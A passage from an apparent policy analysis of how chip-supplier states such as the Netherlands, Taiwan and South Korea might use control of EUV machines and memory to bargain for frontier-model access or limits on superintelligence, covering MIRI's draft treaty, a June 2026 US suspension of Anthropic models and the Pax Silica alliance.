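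Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think building it with present methods would probably lead to human extinction. Their draft agreement, published in November 2025, would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt that could last decades.

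Members would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. MIRI's *Summary* notes that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 calculations, so the ban would rule out new models on the scale of those already in use. Companies could keep running existing models.

Members would check each other by monitoring chips. Within 120 days, each member would move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000, into declared facilities. It would also hand over a register of the chips, update it at least every 90 days, and need approval to move any of them. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because that many H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 calculations and two years to reach 10^24, so owners of smaller clusters could do little prohibited training in a realistic time.

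Inspectors would monitor new chips from the factories that make HBM and processors through packaging, server assembly and installation. Factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The plan therefore depends on access to plants in Taiwan and South Korea. Scher and colleagues also suggest tracking EUV machines.

These states would have much less power than their importance to the plan suggests. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would decide by consensus. Scher and colleagues expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" may join it, which would fit the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. But they also want to keep the council small so that it can act quickly, and MIRI's *Summary* describes it as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the two great powers.

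Without a seat on the council, the supplier states would lose much of the control they have now. Even between members, sales of equipment for making AI chips would need the council's unanimous approval, so Washington or Beijing could veto a delivery from ASML to TSMC. The council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year. The draft's restrictions on research that improves AI chip manufacturing would cover much of what ASML and TSMC do. A member that withdrew would have to give up its advanced chipmaking equipment or make it permanently inoperable, which would be devastating for Taiwan.

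Supplier states would therefore have good reason to demand seats on the council before admitting inspectors. Their position would be unusually strong, because the United States and China would already want the limit and could not verify it without access to the factories. Giving up some control over the agreement would be a smaller concession for them than accepting a limit they opposed. But suppliers would have this leverage only after the two powers had decided to stop the race. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for that is missing, and suggest starting with confidence-building between the two powers.

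### The campaign directed at ASML

On 13 December 2025 around 25 people protested in Amsterdam against the supply of machines to companies developing superintelligence. The organiser, PauseAI, is a campaign group that wants an international moratorium on superintelligence. It asked the Dutch government and ASML to supply only customers that

- commit to the moratorium through binding agreements,
- let an independent commission verify this, and
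- require the same of their own business customers.

The last demand matters most because ASML sells to chipmakers, and the leading AI developers are several firms further down the supply chain. PauseAI does not explain how TSMC would enforce this demand. The commission does not exist, so ASML could not yet tell which customers qualified.

PauseAI argues that ASML already restricts sales for security reasons and has installed ways to shut down its machines remotely. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable TSMC's machines if China invaded Taiwan. These precedents show that a government can restrict sales and that ASML may be able to stop a machine, but both concern China. The Dutch government also imposed its restrictions after heavy American pressure, whereas PauseAI is asking it to act against the wishes of the United States.

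Neither the Dutch government nor ASML appears to have answered the campaign publicly. In November 2026 the foreign ministry objected to outside control over ASML's sales, but it was responding to the American MATCH Act, as Stanciuc reported. A protest by 25 people gave the government little reason to take a position, though it could be the start of a larger movement.

### How quickly a halt in deliveries would work

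A simple calculation shows how much chip factories could still produce with their existing machines if the Dutch government stopped deliveries. Suppose that deliveries of EUV machines stop everywhere on 1 January 2027, under these assumptions:

- Chipmakers had 300 EUV machines in production at the end of 2026, all delivered by the end of 2025. Rallies' *ASML’s Installed Base Management Surges on 2025 System Upgrades and EUV Demand* gives a figure of more than 200, which is best treated as a minimum. ASML's reported sales from 2018 to 2025 add up to about 300.
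- ASML delivers 70 machines a year until the halt. It expects to ship about 65 in 2026, according to ASML's *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) indicates that this figure leaves out the newest "high-NA" model, so the total is probably nearer 70.
- A machine starts adding to chip output a year after delivery. heise online reports that it takes over a year for chips from a new production line to reach shops.
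- All machines produce equally, and chipmakers retire none.
- Without servicing, half of the working machines drop out each year. This rate is a guess.

| End of year | Machines in production, normal deliveries | Halt in deliveries | Halt in deliveries and servicing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 2027 | 370 | 370 | 185 |
| 2028 | 440 | 370 | 93 |
| 2029 | 510 | 370 | 46 |

The halt in deliveries has no effect on output in 2027, because factories are still bringing the machines delivered in 2026 into use. Output then stops growing. By the end of 2029 it is 27 per cent lower than it would have been without the halt, but still higher than before it. The world's stock of AI processors keeps growing, because the factories add new ones every year.

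ASML intends to increase capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and aims for another 30 per cent in 2028. If deliveries grew at that rate, about 580 machines would be in production by the end of 2029, and a halt would cut output by 36 per cent instead of 27.

Chipmakers could make up some of the loss by upgrading their machines. If upgrades continued during the halt and raised each machine's output by 5 per cent a year, output per machine would rise by 16 per cent over three years. TSMC could also make more AI processors and fewer phone chips. If, for illustration, AI processors used a fifth of its EUV capacity, TSMC could double their output by giving up a quarter of its other production.

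Ending servicing would hurt customers much sooner than halting deliveries. In the example, half the machines are out of action within a year, while a halt in deliveries alone would not yet have reduced output. The actual decline could be slower if customers had stocks of parts and skilled technicians, or faster if one part failed in many machines. Grimberg's estimate of weeks or months for some Chinese factories suggests a faster decline. But ending servicing would be a far more drastic threat than refusing to deliver a new machine.

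### Objections to withholding machines

A halt might come too late, because developers could train several more generations of models before chip output fell behind. Investors could react sooner, however. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that customers were ordering machines for 2028 and showing interest in orders for 2029 and even 2030. A credible threat to those deliveries could immediately change decisions about new factories. South Korea could also act faster by withholding HBM. Neither measure would help if the dangerous model were already in training.

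A halt would also harm people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. The factories that buy ASML's most advanced machines make chips for smartphones and personal computers as well as AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*. Phone makers might even suffer first, because AI companies can often pay more for scarce capacity. A condition that covered only AI processors could avoid some of this harm. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could recognise these processors by their large amounts of HBM and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. But if TSMC refused the condition and lost its machines, all its customers would suffer.

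The supplier would bear heavy costs too. At roughly $180 million each, 70 EUV machines a year are worth $12.6 billion. Servicing and upgrades for all of ASML's machines should bring in about €12.3 billion in 2026, more than a quarter of the company's expected sales, based on its first-half results (ASML, 2026), third-quarter figure and fourth-quarter forecast. American retaliation could add to the loss.

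As a smaller measure, the Dutch government could license deliveries first to buyers that accept a safety condition. This would cost ASML little while machines are scarce. Fouquet said that even the planned expansion would not satisfy demand, so ASML could sell a machine withheld from one chipmaker to another. A chipmaker that refused the condition would fall behind its competitors. But only a handful of companies buy EUV machines, and the plan would fail if they all refused together.

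The hardest objection to answer is that developers can improve their models without more chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, less than four months of algorithmic progress would offset the 27 per cent loss of chip output in the example. Efficiency gains would also undermine inspections. To catch models of the same capability, inspectors would have to lower the threshold from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three.

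Even with better algorithms, developers could do more with more chips, and they need computing power to test new ideas. A chip shortage could therefore slow progress without stopping it. To stop it, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes powerful AI cheaper to train, with checks including interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could not impose such a ban abroad through export licences, because a researcher in California who finds a better algorithm needs nothing new from those countries to use it.

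## Proposals for a wider coalition of supplier states

A single supplier state has little hope of imposing safety conditions on American AI developers through its export licences. Several writers therefore propose that supplier states bargain together, though most of these writers prioritise access to frontier models over safety rules. Their proposals became more urgent in June 2026, when the US government cut off foreign access to two leading models for 18 days.

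### The June 2026 cut-off

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details, but officials seemed worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said it had seen the technique expose only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

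The government soon let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had by then agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

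Allied governments had little reason to expect the order. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced it was extending Mythos access to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that a state can withdraw access "in days, without notice, and without regard to alliances".

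Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, thinks the administration had a domestic concern about cybersecurity, used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice, and did not seriously consider its allies. If so, a threat to withhold chips would have had to be public and specific beforehand, because it can only deter officials who think of it before they act.

### Chips in exchange for access

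Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought had published a plan by late May. Davidson expects American companies to develop superintelligence and fears that the United States will then dominate every other country. In the plan's first stage, middle powers would keep supplying chips and equipment and help the United States stay ahead of China. In return, their companies would get frontier models on the same terms as American companies, and their armed forces would get comparable access.

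Davidson thinks the suppliers need a credible alternative to make Washington agree, and that China is the only one. If the United States refused them access, they would threaten to sell their chips and equipment to China instead. Davidson admits that governments would not consider this today. It would also be hard to carry out. The Dutch could not redirect EUV machines to China against American wishes, because ASML needs the light source from San Diego. Taiwan has promised the United States that it will make no AI agreements with China, and would be turning to a country that claims its territory. China may not be a reliable source of models either, since Taipei Times (2026) reports that Beijing is weighing restrictions on foreign access to some of its leading ones.

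The United States might also break the bargain once it had superintelligence and no longer needed allied chips. Davidson suggests that allies could eventually demand kill switches, which would let them destroy American data centres if they lost access. The United States would probably refuse to give foreign governments such power over its most valuable infrastructure unless it already needed them badly.

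*The Future's Not Set*, Ward-Jackson's reply to Leicht, also asks for access but does not rely on a turn to China. Ward-Jackson wants middle powers to pool their chokepoints, an idea the essay credits to an Economist article by Judith Dada. The Netherlands would contribute ASML, South Korea its memory chips, Japan its chipmaking equipment, and Canada and Norway their energy. Ward-Jackson accepts that ASML gave the Dutch almost no leverage in the export-control talks, because the United States could escalate in security, finance and trade. A group of states would have more ways to respond.

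Pooling would add less damage than the length of this list suggests. AI chipmakers need both EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a long enough halt in either would hurt them badly, and withholding both would not double the harm. South Korea's main contribution would be speed, since customers would run out of HBM long before they felt a lack of new EUV machines. Pooling would also help where members' companies compete, as ASML and Nikon do in DUV machines, because customers could not switch from one supplier to the other.

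A wider coalition would help its members mainly by letting them face retaliation together. Tariffs on six trading partners would also hurt the United States more than tariffs on one. But Japan and South Korea would still depend on American troops, which Canada and Norway cannot replace.

Ward-Jackson argues that a coalition of this kind is worth trying first because its members have little to lose. The chokepoints already exist, and if the United States still refused access, the members could use the same organisation to build their own model. Ward-Jackson probably understates the damage that failure could do. If the coalition threatened to withhold chips and then broke up, its customers would have a reason to look for other suppliers, and the United States might impose tariffs on its members.

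### A joint frontier model

Ward-Jackson wants to postpone the larger project, a frontier AI company owned by a group of states. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) had already proposed a similar partnership, with the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Leicht estimates that it would cost about $500 billion over four years, though the main items in that estimate are rough guesses.

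| Item | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275 to 300 |
| Payments and subsidies to reduce domestic opposition | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies and teams | 25 |
| Renting computing power at the start | 25 |
| Energy and electricity grids | 13 |
| Use of foreign AI coding agents | 3 |
| Total | 486 to 511 |

The project would need about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell processors, and the United States could block their export. Leicht proposes using the members' chokepoints to prevent that, and calls this a "coercion shield". If the United States blocked the exports, the members would withhold EUV machines and raw materials, as well as memory if South Korea had joined.

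Leicht expects this to work better than earlier ideas for using ASML, partly because the demand is modest. The United States would only have to let Nvidia continue selling to a project that many Americans would expect to fail. Nvidia would have reason to argue for this in Washington, since it wants more customers and depends on the machines and memory the coalition could withhold. In terms of the earlier bargaining model, the large state would lose little by conceding.

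The coalition's likely membership weakens the shield. Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia could form a coalition at short notice, but doubts that South Korea, Japan or Britain would reliably join, given their relations with the United States and need for security guarantees. Without South Korea, the coalition could not withhold HBM and would have to rely mainly on ASML. But in the earlier calculation, halting ASML's EUV deliveries did not reduce chip output in the first year. Leicht hopes the project could have a frontier model within about two years of its launch, so the threat might not take effect for much of that time.

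Leicht does not expect governments to try any of this, because it would mean staking their public finances on a technology they still regard as speculative. Waiting also raises the cost, by about $100 billion every six months according to *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, a summary of an interview. A project that would have cost $500 billion in June 2026 would therefore cost about $600 billion by December.

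Leicht would rather have middle powers keep assets that will stay scarce as AI improves, especially advanced manufacturing. According to the interview summary, the owner of a robotics factory should not sell it for a few billion dollars now, because doing so might mean giving up a share of the AI economy for decades. Countries would also have to modernise their factories so that frontier models could work with them. Otherwise the United States could build the same capacity at home. Chatham House gives a similar warning about selling AI companies, citing DeepMind, a British company that Google bought in 2014 for over $500 million.

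Governments can also offer AI companies scarce data centre capacity. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers AI risks, Leicht suggests that a country could build a one-gigawatt data centre within one to two years and ask an AI company for equal access in return. A country could do this without a coalition or threats, and most of the chip suppliers' advantages would be irrelevant.

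### Limits on superintelligence

Davidson's second stage is closer to AI safety. If the United States seemed to be heading for total dominance, middle powers would first demand a pause or slowdown. They would also demand that American developers design superintelligence to refuse any order to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Davidson hopes the United States would accept this, because it could still become as rich as it liked.

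The demand would be difficult to verify. Inspectors could check how a company had trained a model, but the government might later retrain it, switch it off or build a stronger one without the restriction. Davidson concludes that a truly binding promise would require the United States to permanently hand military and political power to AI, which many Americans would find insane. Two smaller demands look more achievable. Allies could ask to see the principles that govern AI models used by the US government, and ask that military AI obey international law. Davidson wants allies to start before the United States pulls further ahead.

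Another proposal is a treaty among middle powers aimed at preventing anyone from developing superintelligence. It could start without the United States or China, whereas Scher and colleagues' draft agreement starts with both. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of their AI services. If a country continued dangerous research, members would impose sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. At the extreme, members could treat the most dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

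The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population, so early members would not have to confront the United States before enough others had joined. The output condition is easy to meet, since the EU, Japan, South Korea and Britain together produce more than a fifth of the world's output. But those four have only about 700 million people, and the population condition requires more than 1.6 billion. To take effect, the treaty would therefore need India, or several other very large countries, to join the chip suppliers and their allies.

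Members would agree in advance which penalty follows each violation and apply it together. A government would then find it harder to claim that its case was special, and the target could not easily single out one country for retaliation. The penalties might still fail if the United States or China believed that superintelligence was near, because a government expecting a decisive advantage might accept several years of isolation to get it. This weakness is acknowledged in the plan.

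### The temptation to make a separate deal

A coalition can fail even if every member wants it to succeed, because the United States can offer one of them something better. Leicht imagines the United States offering Britain large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls, and doubts that Britain would refuse. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to help bring middle powers together. Britain's close ties to Washington could make it a useful leader, but they also make a separate deal more likely.

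An example with invented numbers shows how large such an offer would have to be. Six states demand an access agreement worth 50 to each of them. If any state leaves, the demand fails and each remaining member loses 10 to retaliation. Each state believes that every other member has a 90 per cent chance of staying, whatever the others do. The chance that all five stay is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent. Staying is therefore worth

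0.59 × 50 − 0.41 × 10 ≈ 25.

The United States could persuade a state to leave the coalition by offering it slightly more than 25, which is half of what the state would have gained if the coalition had held.

| Members | Chance that each other member stays | Deposit lost by leaving | Offer needed to persuade a member to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 0 | 39 |
| 6 | 90% | 0 | 25 |
| 6 | 90% | 10 | 35 |
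| 6 | 95% | 10 | 46 |

A deposit makes leaving more expensive and gives each member more confidence in the others. Leicht proposes something similar for the joint model, with members irrevocably committing most of their money, staff and infrastructure. Such a commitment is harder for a coalition based on chokepoints. The Dutch government could put money into a common fund, but it could hardly hand over its right to license ASML's exports.

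The example assumes that the coalition fails if any member leaves, which is too strict for some products. EUV machines would be just as hard to replace if South Korea left. But retaliation would then be concentrated on fewer members, and a state that expected others to leave would want to go first, while the United States was still willing to reward it for leaving.

The EU somewhat reduces the number of separate bargains because its members share a trade policy. But Farrell thinks its mix of national and European powers makes it harder for the EU to build chokepoint power. South Korea has a different reason to stay out. The United States has promised that tariffs on Korean chips will be no worse than those on Taiwan's, so South Korea can benefit from a good Taiwanese deal without taking any risk to get it.

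Several of the proposals also recommend separate deals. Davidson and Leicht suggest offering data centres to AI companies in return for access. A country that already had guaranteed access would have less reason to risk it for the other coalition members.

### Who joined Pax Silica

The supplier states have so far coordinated mainly under American leadership. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other inputs for AI. Japan and South Korea signed early, while the Netherlands and the EU stayed out, according to Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*. Bits&Chips notes that Taiwan is not an official member, presumably because China claims the island.

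The European Commission wanted EU governments to join Pax Silica as a bloc. France held up the decision in March 2026 and described the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe (Agence Europe's *Semiconductors*). Meanwhile, Greece, Finland and Sweden signed separately (The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*). The Commission eventually won over the doubters with guarantees about how the initiative would work and what role member states would have (Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join*). The Dutch trade minister signed on 24 June. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature the next day.

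Both signed while Fable 5 was unavailable. They could have withheld their signatures until the United States restored access, but there is no public sign that they tried. The Dutch government's *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026) gives economic security, investment and jobs as reasons for joining and does not mention access to models. But the signatures might have given them little leverage, because the declaration is non-binding and the EU had been preparing to join for months.

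Joining Pax Silica has not committed the Dutch to give up control of ASML, and it may help them withstand Chinese pressure over minerals. It did not settle their dispute with Washington over the MATCH Act, which was still open when they joined (Tom's Hardware, *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance*, 2026). EU governments later supported the Dutch against the bill, but they were defending ASML's freedom to sell, not a plan to withhold its machines.

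On 15 November ten governments signed a further declaration in San Francisco. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), the signatories included Japan, South Korea, Britain and India, but not the Netherlands or the EU. It is unclear whether the Europeans declined or the United States invited only early members to what it called a "Founders Retreat". The declaration proposed five working groups, on subjects such as AI adoption, supply chains and technology security. None has frontier model testing as its named subject.

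The proposed treaty against superintelligence would have trouble reaching its population threshold without India. Membership of Pax Silica would not legally prevent India from joining the treaty, but it gives the United States another relationship it can use to discourage India from signing.

### The draft letter on "duplicative" groups

In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI opportunities. The recipients include Japan, Australia and South Korea, according to Fortune's *The US government wants allies to pick a side* (2026). Under the draft, they would have to choose between Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The State Department would not comment, and it is not known whether it sent the letter.

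The draft's immediate target seems to be the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan had joined both groups, and an American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways". Because the draft doesn't name China, Brookings reads it as a possible warning against independent cooperation among middle powers as well. The official's explanation makes that reading less certain, but a coalition formed to withhold chips from American companies would clearly conflict with what Washington expects of its partners.

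Brookings also expects some American resistance to milder forms of cooperation. The United States could attach conditions to licences for Nvidia's processors, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or use its security relationships to discourage members. A coalition would have to prepare for this before making its first demand, for example by stockpiling processors.

### When chokepoints matter most

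In a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the right strategy depends on how fast frontier models improve and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap or freely available ones. These two variables produce four scenarios, which they call "Chokepoint World", "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Adopt for Advantage".

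In the Chokepoint World scenario, models improve quickly and the best are far ahead of the rest. Developers have learned to stop competitors from copying their models, and only countries with vast computing power can keep up. The United States then has strong reasons to keep the best models for itself, especially if they are useful in war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that a position in the supply chain may be the best protection for some middle powers in this world, and that one is worth having in almost every future they consider.

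Chokepoints may also be hardest to use if frontier models have great military value. The United States would lose more by sharing such a model than by sharing an ordinary commercial one, so it would resist suppliers' demands more strongly. It would also have more reason to take control of foreign suppliers or replace them. A supplier's threat could therefore do the most damage when Washington was least willing to give in.

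If the gap between open-weight and closed models is small, a country that loses access can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It would then gain less from an access guarantee and should risk less to get one. Evidence from July 2026 suggests the gap was narrowing but still large for some purposes. Woodward and Rogoyski describe British and American tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times. On a harder test of 41 recent software flaws, the best closed models gained the ability to run code of their own choosing on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would have seen a somewhat smaller difference.

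A small gap between the leading models and open-weight models would also make safety rules harder to enforce through the chip supply. A rule for a few American developers would cover less of the danger if many other organisations could download and modify a model almost as capable as theirs.

### Whether leverage deepens dependence

The economist Cristina Caffarra rejects the whole approach in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), which attacks Leicht's later proposal to combine American models with European manufacturing. Leicht argues that American companies would keep to such a bargain because they need European data centres and industrial expertise. Caffarra replies that what matters is who controls the system once a factory relies on a model. If American companies provide both the model and the computing power, she argues, they can take most of the profits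 and later worsen the terms, and Europe's dependence would spread from the cloud to its factories.

This is Hirschman's "influence effect" again, in which the side that would find it easier to leave has the power. The argument is strongest against offers of data centres, industrial data and joint ventures, because these tie a country more closely to its supplier. It applies less to ASML's machines and Korean memory, which the Netherlands and South Korea can sell without adopting an American model, while keeping the power to stop later deliveries.

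Caffarra wants Europe to build its own computing power and AI systems, and doubts that frontier models are as essential as Leicht thinks. If smaller, specialised models are good enough for most factories, Europe could avoid the bargain at moderate cost. If they aren't, Leicht's $500 billion estimate suggests how expensive independence would be.

Brookings also proposes that middle powers become less dependent without threatening to withhold chips and equipment. Europe, Japan and South Korea would jointly buy and develop AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and other critical systems, where customers may value a trusted supplier more than the best model. They would also share large training runs and testing. Because the plan requires nothing from the United States, members would have fewer reasons to leave for a separate deal.

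The effort would still be expensive and only partly independent. Brookings expects it to need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide tens of billions. Noetra, a Japanese project that Brookings cites as one model, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which the United States could restrict as well.

### Access and safety

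A government that wants access to frontier models and one that wants them to be safer may make opposite demands. In June the United States withdrew two models because of a claimed security flaw, and its allies had an interest in getting them back quickly. Anthropic thought the flaw too minor to justify the order. But if it had been serious, an access guarantee that prevented the withdrawal would have made people less safe.

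The two aims also conflict because they rely on the same leverage. Under Davidson's plan, suppliers would keep sending chips to the United States as long as it shared its models. If they later withheld chips to force a slowdown, they would break the agreement and could lose access to the models. Losing access would do more harm the longer their companies and armed forces had relied on them. Davidson acknowledges that stronger middle powers might increase competition in AI, and that alerting them to superintelligence could make it arrive sooner, but also thinks these countries could press the United States and China to slow down.

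Leicht's joint model would add another developer to the race. Its member governments would own most of it and could insist on strict testing. But after spending $500 billion to reach the frontier, they would find it painful to delay a release. The treaty against superintelligence would forbid the project from developing it.

Some demands would serve both aims. Anthropic worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards before release. Supplier states could ask for the same access for their own institutes, so that they could look for dangers and learn about new models in advance. They could also ask to see the evidence before the United States blocked a model they relied on, except in an emergency. Anthropic wants such decisions to follow a fair and transparent legal process. The United States would give up much less by granting these requests than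 by sharing every model or limiting its own development. A small coalition could make them without threatening to stop chip deliveries.
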